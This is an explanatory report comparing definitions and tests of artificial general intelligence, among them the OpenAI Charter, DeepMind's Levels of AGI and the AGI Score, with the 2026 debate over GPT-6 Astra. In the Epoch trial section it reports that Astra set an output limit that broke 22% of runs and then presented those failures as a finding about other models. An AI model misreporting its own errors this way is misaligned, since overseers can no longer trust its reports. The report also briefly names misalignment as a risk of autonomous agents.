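# Competing Definitions of AGI

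## Where the term "AGI" came from and how AI companies define it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, but people disagree about exactly what that requires. Several leading AI companies aim to build AGI, but researchers have never agreed on a test for whether someone has built it.

In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI's arrival "might be about this model" and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He had been more direct before the launch, telling the technology analyst Ben Thompson, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Thompson published the conversation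 the day after the release as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026).

This was Brockman's own opinion, and he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When someone at the briefing asked for a formal declaration, he avoided making one. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached legal consequences to AGI, but Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange from a report by Frederic Lardinois in The New Stack.

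Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips for Astra, and that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Texas data center. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Huang had said much the same in March, so Astra cannot have been what first persuaded him.

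The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, responded on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Many of these comparisons were hard to make. For example, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. That same month OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalized and checked it.

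### Origin of the term

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud applied it to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in 2001. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book they edited, published in 2007.

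This small community put the emphasis on the word "general". Most AI researchers of the time built programs for single problems, such as chess, and earlier disappointments had made them wary of more ambitious goals. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who talked about real thinking machines risked being taken for a crank. Goertzel and others expected machines to pass the human level eventually, and considered that level "an arbitrary point" on the way to superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks.

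Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. He distinguishes generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, from performance, how well it does a task compared with people. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance but almost no generality. The first large language models had high generality but low performance, and Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that this generality meant AGI had already arrived. Someone who thinks AGI also requires high performance can accept all their evidence and still reject their conclusion.

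### Five choices in any definition

Anyone who wants to turn the term into something testable has to make five choices:

- Which tasks count? They might be all paid work, all mental tasks, or only the learning of unfamiliar skills. Physical work may be in or out.
- Compared with whom? The comparison group might be typical adults, trained professionals or the best people alive. Researchers often express the result as a percentile, the share of the group that a person or system outperforms. A program that drafts contracts better than 90% of adults is at the 90th percentile of adults, and may still be worse than nearly every lawyer.
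- How well, and on how many of the tasks? Current models have a jagged profile, a mix of very strong and very weak abilities in one system. An average hides the weak spots, while a rule that every task must reach the standard lets a single one of them decide the verdict.
- Ability shown in a test, or effect in the world? Most evidence of ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Effects show up in jobs, output and prices, usually later.
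- Who judges? It could be the developer, an outside body, a court or the public.

The jagged profile explains much of the disagreement among people who have used the same models. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales focused on weaknesses and was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

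### The OpenAI Charter

In its 2018 Charter, which states the principles behind its mission, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct each step, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. The plural "systems" could mean that each AGI must meet the standard alone, or that a company may add up the abilities of several models, a practice the AGI Society objected to in Astra's case.

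"Outperform" means that a system must do better than humans, not just match them. It is unclear whether a system that does equal work at a tenth of the cost outperforms a person or is only cheaper. "Humans" could mean people in general or people who do the job for a living. Most adults cannot perform surgery or audit a bank, so comparing a system with people in general would make the test far too easy for skilled work. For the definition to be meaningful, the comparison has to be with working practitioners.

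"Most" presumably means more than half, but counting by occupations, hours worked or wages paid gives different results, because a well-paid profession can employ few people. The mix of work also changes. When machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall, and people shift to work that machines do badly. A system might therefore meet the definition for the economy of 2018 but not for the economy that exists after it is widely used. OpenAI's definition also makes no exception for physical labor, such as plumbing and nursing, so on a literal reading excellent software might not be enough without capable robots.

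The Charter names no judge and no test.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected to this definition in *Levels of AGI* (2023) because some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price. These may affect earnings indirectly, through a novel's sales or a manager's success, but it is doubtful that prices capture all of them. *Levels of AGI* instead proposes a scale that rates AI systems by their breadth and skill compared with people. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age in 2026 that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in any of these could alter which systems count as AGI, even if the systems themselves stayed the same.

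Their other objection is that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do valuable work but never do it because of laws, ethics or public resistance. This is a fair objection to definitions based on revenue, but it doesn't fit the Charter's wording very well. "Economically valuable" describes the work, which is valuable because people already pay others to do it. A system that beats surgeons in a controlled trial outperforms them at valuable work even if no hospital may legally use it. A realistic trial is enough to test most office work, but some jobs, such as running a company, are hard to test outside real use, and the objection still has some force for those.

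OpenAI also describes AGI differently in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This wording omits the Charter's references to work and autonomy. Johnson asked which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with which tools.

The definition matters because OpenAI attached commitments to it. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment to that end. Most unusually, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, because it feared a race late in AGI's development with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

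To apply that clause, someone has to forecast when a rival will reach a threshold that nobody can yet measure and decide whether the rival is safety-conscious. OpenAI did not assign either task to an outsider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google competed throughout the two years before September 2026, which were the kind of period the clause was written for if Brockman is right about Astra.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issued a newer set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define AGI. It does not mention or withdraw the Charter, and it does not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. In the passage closest to that promise, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

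### A trial on economically valuable work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run the sort of trial the Charter's definition calls for, using its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new hire. It had one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

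Epoch graded the output on the points it would check in an employee's work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks. The models may also have met the easier points, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to replacing an employee. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

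Further results, with newer models, followed on November 17. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level in analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they chose their own output over better human work.

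The 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is a good reason to distrust benchmarks as a measure of job performance. But the trial is limited to a handful of computer-based tasks at one specialist organization, and its standard is that of a skilled employee. The choice of tasks also lowers scores. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

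The Remote Labor Index covers a wider sample of work by testing AI agents on real paid freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a professional delivered. The best agent at the benchmark's launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Despite this rapid improvement, the score is still far below the "most" in the Charter's definition. Newer models would probably score higher, but on the evidence so far, Astra does not meet that definition if "humans" means people who do the work for a living.

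### Other definitions

Legg, now at Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar for skill but allows fewer gaps in ability. Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can. In a December 2025 interview on Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg suggested testing a system on a broad set of tasks with known human results, then having a team spend a month or more looking for ordinary mental tasks that it fails. A system with uneven abilities could satisfy the Charter, which requires only most work, and still fail this check on one childish mistake. Legg does not think any system has passed the threshold. On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

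Demis Hassabis, also a founder of DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. The article also described a test he has proposed, which would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff date keeps the system from recalling the answer. Almost no human could pass this test, so it compares the system with Einstein rather than with people in general. Passing would be strong evidence that the system is capable of scientific invention, but would provide little evidence about its other cognitive abilities.

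The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, cares much more about how efficiently a system learns new skills than about what it already knows. In its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent enters unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The AGI Society noted that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps, and that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize considered this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it had cautioned that even a perfect score would not be proof. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, applies the idea of efficiency to training as well, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the entire internet.

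Anthropic, the maker of Claude, mostly uses the term "powerful AI" instead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) because he considered "AGI" imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker would, and able to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It also runs as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats this description. The standard is well above Legg's, which is based on a typical person, and it covers scale as well as ability. Because the number of copies depends on how many chips a company owns, one company could meet the definition while another with an identical model does not.

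## Levels of AGI, a scale of breadth and skill compared with people

Each of the definitions so far describes a single threshold. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead, so that people could discuss how far a system has come without first agreeing on where AGI begins. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the conference version of *Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

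- A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. The system need not be conscious or think like a person.
- It should measure both generality and performance.
- It should cover cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones, and metacognitive tasks, which turn on managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability adds to generality but is not a requirement.
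- A system qualifies by what it could do, even if nobody has put it to use.
- The tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even when those are harder to score than a standard benchmark.
- The definition should mark stages on the way to AGI. The model here is the set of levels for self-driving cars, which helped people discuss policy and progress more clearly.

### The grid

The scale has two columns for generality and six rows for performance. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples below come from the paper and mostly date from 2023 or earlier.

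| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
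| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the original version. The revision of September 2025 uses "Exceptional", which the authors think describes the level better.

From Level 2 up, a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes with the task. For writing in English, the group is adults who are literate and fluent in English, many of whom write badly, while for surgery it is surgeons. Hardly anyone can match the average surgeon, the average programmer and the average translator, so a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any individual.

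Morris and colleagues do not always keep to this comparison. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the Expert level requires it to beat 90% of people who *can* draw. They call their ratings approximate. A rating also depends partly on who uses the system. They add that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work.

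The grid is also much coarser on generality than on performance. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized it in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Their complaint is reasonable, because a system that handles all office work but cannot learn a new game fits neither column well.

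### How a system gets its rating

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them, and may be far better on some.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues applied this rule to the chatbots of the day, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. They judged the chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall. That rating is now out of date, and weakness in mathematics is no longer a reason for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to the AGI Society.

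A system's level depends on what "most" means. Suppose a system scores at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six tasks in a ten-task benchmark, at the 70th and 55th percentiles on two more, and at the 30th and 15th on the last two. It is above the median on eight of the ten tasks.

- If "most" means 80%, the system is Competent.
- If "most" means 90%, it would need a ninth task at the median, and it drops to Emerging.
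- If "most" means more than half, its six best tasks are enough to make it Expert.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the share the system must pass. Suppose the testers add ten tasks and the system beats the median on all of them. It now passes 18 of 20, or 90%, and is Competent even under the stricter rule, although the system has not changed.

Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. They do not list the tasks either, because they think nobody can list everything a general system might do, so a benchmark should keep growing as testers agree on new tasks. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If none are, a system that cannot learn a new skill could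 fail that task and still pass by doing well on the others.

The rule for denying a rating is also a problem. "Levels of AGI" says that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Taken literally, this would let a handful of failures disqualify a system that passes 95% of the benchmark. The rule is probably meant as a way to look for important gaps, since the paper also says that some failures are too specialized or unusual to matter, but someone still has to decide which failures those are.

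Few published ratings place 2026 models on this scale. The consultancy Forrester responded to the September claims about Astra with *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a title that recalls Level 2, "Competent". Any such verdict is a matter of judgment without agreement on which tasks to count and what share of them a model must perform at that level. Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a less favorable verdict.

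### Where other definitions fall on the scale

Morris and colleagues wanted the scale to accommodate rival definitions. Their Emerging level covers the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still defended that view in September 2026, arguing to Musser that predicting the next word requires extensive knowledge of the world, so a system that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. On this scale, his claim is compatible with the claim that AGI has not arrived, if each side says which level it means.

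Most older definitions fall at Competent, including Shane Legg's, which is based on what people can typically do.

"Levels of AGI" places the OpenAI Charter's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Exceptional. This looks too high. A system slightly better than the median practitioner in most occupations would outperform typical workers at most work, which is close to the Competent standard. The Charter's definition matches the 99th percentile only if "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly all of them. The paper's discussion of risk also supports a lower level, since it predicts that AI will replace labor in more and more industries at the Expert level.

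Google DeepMind has since used the Competent level as its working definition of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), first issued in June, defines AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which it equates with Competent AGI. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". A later revision keeps this wording even though it discusses OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September.

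The two standards differ slightly, however. The median adult cannot write software, so matching that person at programming is far easier than matching the median adult who can program, which is what the original scale requires. Genewein and colleagues say they use the term informally, and an exact threshold matters little for their subject, how AI might develop after AGI.

Genewein and colleagues also set a higher standard for superintelligence than Morris and colleagues, who require a system to do better than any individual human across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks, such as tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because human performance rises as tools improve. *Levels of AGI* leaves a version of this problem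 open, since it does not settle whether the people in the comparison group may use AI tools. If they may, the median will rise as AI improves.

### The separate scale of autonomy

The Charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues treat it as a separate question, with its own six levels.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to make it work |
|---|---|---|
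| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine steps | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
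| 5: Agent | The AI works on its own | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

More capable systems can work with more autonomy, but the people who deploy them can choose to give them less. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, people would still have reasons to drive, such as learning how, taking a licensing exam, enjoying it, or coping when sensors fail in extreme weather. A hospital that owned an Exceptional AGI could likewise require a doctor to make every decision, and this would not change the system's rating.

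This separation helps manage risk, because the dangers depend on both scales. For example, "Levels of AGI" lists excessive trust in the AI's answers as a risk at the Consultant level. At the Agent level, it lists the concentration of power and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its operators did not intend.

The third column contains predictions. *Levels of AGI* allows for exceptions, because a general system with uneven abilities may be good enough at one kind of task to work with more autonomy there. AI research seems to be one such task. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, said on a company podcast that AI agents plan and evaluate some of the experiments for the next Gemini, as Schock reported in *Deepmind* (2026). These agents do more than a consultant does, though the company's researchers do not think AGI has arrived.

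In 2024, OpenAI told employees about a five-stage scale that combines ability with autonomy: conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that can take actions, AI that can aid in invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the term AGI is not on the list, so it is unclear which stage would count as AGI. The stages as reported also don't specify which people the AI is compared with or how well it must perform to reach each stage. The scale also assumes an order that a system with uneven abilities need not follow, since a model might contribute to an invention while still failing at everyday problems.

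### A test that measures ten mental abilities

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a plan for the testing that *Levels of AGI* had left undone. The paper, whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

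Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten scores, with no overall verdict.

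A profile avoids the argument over what "most" means. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. A profile can still hide weaknesses within a faculty, depending on how task scores are combined, which they leave open. Memory, for example, includes both knowledge of facts and the ability to keep track of particular events. If the scores were averaged, a model that knows far more facts than any person might score well on memory even if it soon loses track of what happened in a conversation.

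The new plan also changes the comparison group from adults who have the skill in question, as in *Levels of AGI*, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high school diploma. This makes little difference for things nearly every adult can do, such as recognizing objects or following a conversation, but it greatly lowers the standard for specialized work, because most people in the sample lack the skill. A system could therefore score above the median on all ten faculties and still be unable to do most skilled jobs.

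That choice is defensible if the aim is to detect ordinary human abilities, which is closer to what Legg means by "Minimal AGI". But it means that a result from the new test cannot be read directly as a level on the old scale. Burnell and colleagues say that such tests do not replace trials of a system in the job it will do.

Tools also complicate the comparison. The plan is to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, and to give human participants the same tools. But if a test of historical knowledge allows internet searches, it no longer measures memory. The surrounding software can also greatly affect scores, as Astra's very different ARC-AGI-3 results under two setups show. Results also vary when a system repeats the same task, so Burnell and colleagues want a margin of uncertainty on every score. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a separate consistency test, Humanity's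 First Exam, which checks whether models can answer simple questions reliably across retries and slight changes in wording, as Levytam reported in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (2026).

Burnell and colleagues published three profiles, all of hypothetical systems, and no profile of a real model appears to have followed. Several faculties lack good tests. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The outcome may not have helped much. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, community members complained that one of the four grand prizes went to low-quality, AI-generated work.

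According to Schock, Kavukcuoglu said that there will never be an AGI benchmark, and that the sign of AGI will be whether people leave decisions to AI products. This conflicts with the principle that a system should qualify by its potential, since people can only leave decisions to a product they are using. Trust is also a poor measure of ability. People may refuse to rely on a system that outperforms them, or rely on one that makes serious mistakes, which is the danger that Morris and colleagues listed at the Consultant level.

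## The AGI Score, a test of AI on human mental abilities

Google DeepMind's plan for testing ten mental faculties produces a profile with no overall verdict. Five months earlier, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors had published a test that does give a verdict. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range and depth of a person's abilities. The test gives an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

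The AGI Score's list of abilities comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities with tests. For more than a century, psychologists have given many different tests to large groups of people and used a method called factor analysis to find sets of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The tests in each set probably draw on a common ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow ones, such as scanning a maze for the way out, at the bottom.

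Hendrycks and colleagues chose CHC theory because they consider it the best-supported model of human intelligence, and because almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. Co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop the theory. It also supplies tests that isolate one ability at a time, whereas on a general task, strength in one ability can mask weakness in another. They adapted the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total.

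| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
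| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

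### How people grade it

The AGI Score uses task descriptions and examples instead of a fixed dataset that a computer can mark. Anyone can give a model the tasks and grade its answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues name existing benchmarks for some tasks, but they usually treat passing these as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can do well on a dataset without having the underlying ability. They also say graders should reword questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

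This approach lets testers replace a benchmark once it becomes too easy. But two careful graders can reach different totals for the same model, and the paper leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

GPT-5's score of 7 for on-the-spot reasoning is the sum of five grades:

- Deduction, 2 of 2. Human-level accuracy on a set of logic questions earns full marks.
- Induction, 2 of 4. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Half the marks are for puzzles described in words and half for the same kind of puzzle in pictures. For each half, a system gets one point at the 50th percentile of people and two at the 90th.
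- Theory of mind, 2 of 2. The system has to work out what other people know or believe.
- Planning, 1 of 1. One example is a trip through three cities with fixed dates and limited flights.
- Adaptation, 0 of 1. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker has to discover a hidden sorting rule from feedback, then notice when the rule changes without warning.

GPT-5 probably earned its two points for induction on puzzles described in words. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when they were described in words than when they were given as raw images.

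The standard for full marks is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, and few adults, if any, would meet it. It includes scoring at the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles, doing competition-level geometry and multivariable calculus, and generating short realistic videos, which no person can do unaided. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not a typical college graduate.

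### Long-term memory and the models of 2026

To test long-term memory storage, graders give a system something new to remember, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or a user's preferred way of signing emails. After the equivalent of two days to a week of other experiences, they open a new session, switch off external tools, and check what the system remembers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 remembered nothing. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, so it loses what it picks up in a session unless other software saves it.

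Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The 57% therefore dates from 2025, and some of the gaps have probably narrowed since. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the paper relates to that ability.

There is less sign of progress on memory. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) includes a spot check of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks that depend on facts from earlier sessions. Without a separate memory system, neither model completed any of the tasks. This was almost inevitable, since the models could not see those facts, but it confirms that greater general ability does not make up for the missing memory. Forrester likewise judged that Astra's ability to teach itself lasts for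 only one session.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI Score, expects ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps. For memory, he and Hiscott think the field needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A model could pass 95% with little more than half marks for memory storage, so the forecast does not depend on solving memory storage completely.

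### Whether workarounds count

Developers already give models a kind of memory by putting notes from earlier work into the context window, the text a model can take in at once, or by connecting the model to a database it can search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. Their memory tests rule out both methods.

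According to "A Definition of AGI", long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and work poorly for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. A database can return stored facts, but the paper does not consider this a substitute for learning from experience. It argues that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

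Memory software recalls facts better than this suggests. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) tested a program that organizes and stores information from past conversations. With this program, a model small enough to run on one high-end consumer graphics card matched or beat rival memory systems built on GPT-4o in a test of questions about long chat histories. The model also did better with the program than with the whole history in its context window. Over several weeks, though, a new employee does much more than recall facts, including getting better at the job.

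Critics also find the line between abilities and workarounds arbitrary. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why chain of thought is not a workaround too, since a model that writes out intermediate steps is using writing to make up for weak logic. GPT-5 could use chain of thought during the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues are also not entirely consistent about tools, because they allow web searches for questions on current affairs.

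*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write anything down. Google DeepMind's plan to test systems with their tools reflects a similar view.

Whether a workaround should count depends on the purpose of the test. Testers who want to find a system's weaknesses have good reason to disable any workarounds that hide them. But if they want to know whether a system matches a well-educated adult, they should test it with its tools, because adults use notes and search engines too. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the workarounds fail over long periods, a test lasting several weeks would reveal this even with tools allowed.

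### How the averaging rule changes the total

The AGI Score is the ordinary average of ten scores. GPT-5's scores, as percentages of full marks, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, so its AGI Score is 57%. The median is 50%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero.

GPT-5's total also depends on the weights. It would fall to 52% if long-term memory storage counted twice, and rise to 61% if storage and retrieval were a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to emphasize breadth. They also warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, which would severely limit what it could do, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts,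 but that analogy supports a geometric mean better than the arithmetic mean they use.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a penalty for weak spots into the score. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and n is how many there are. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0, the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. For two scores of 90 and 10, these three averages are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati then takes the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1:

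AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGIₚ dp

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati used slightly earlier figures, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.

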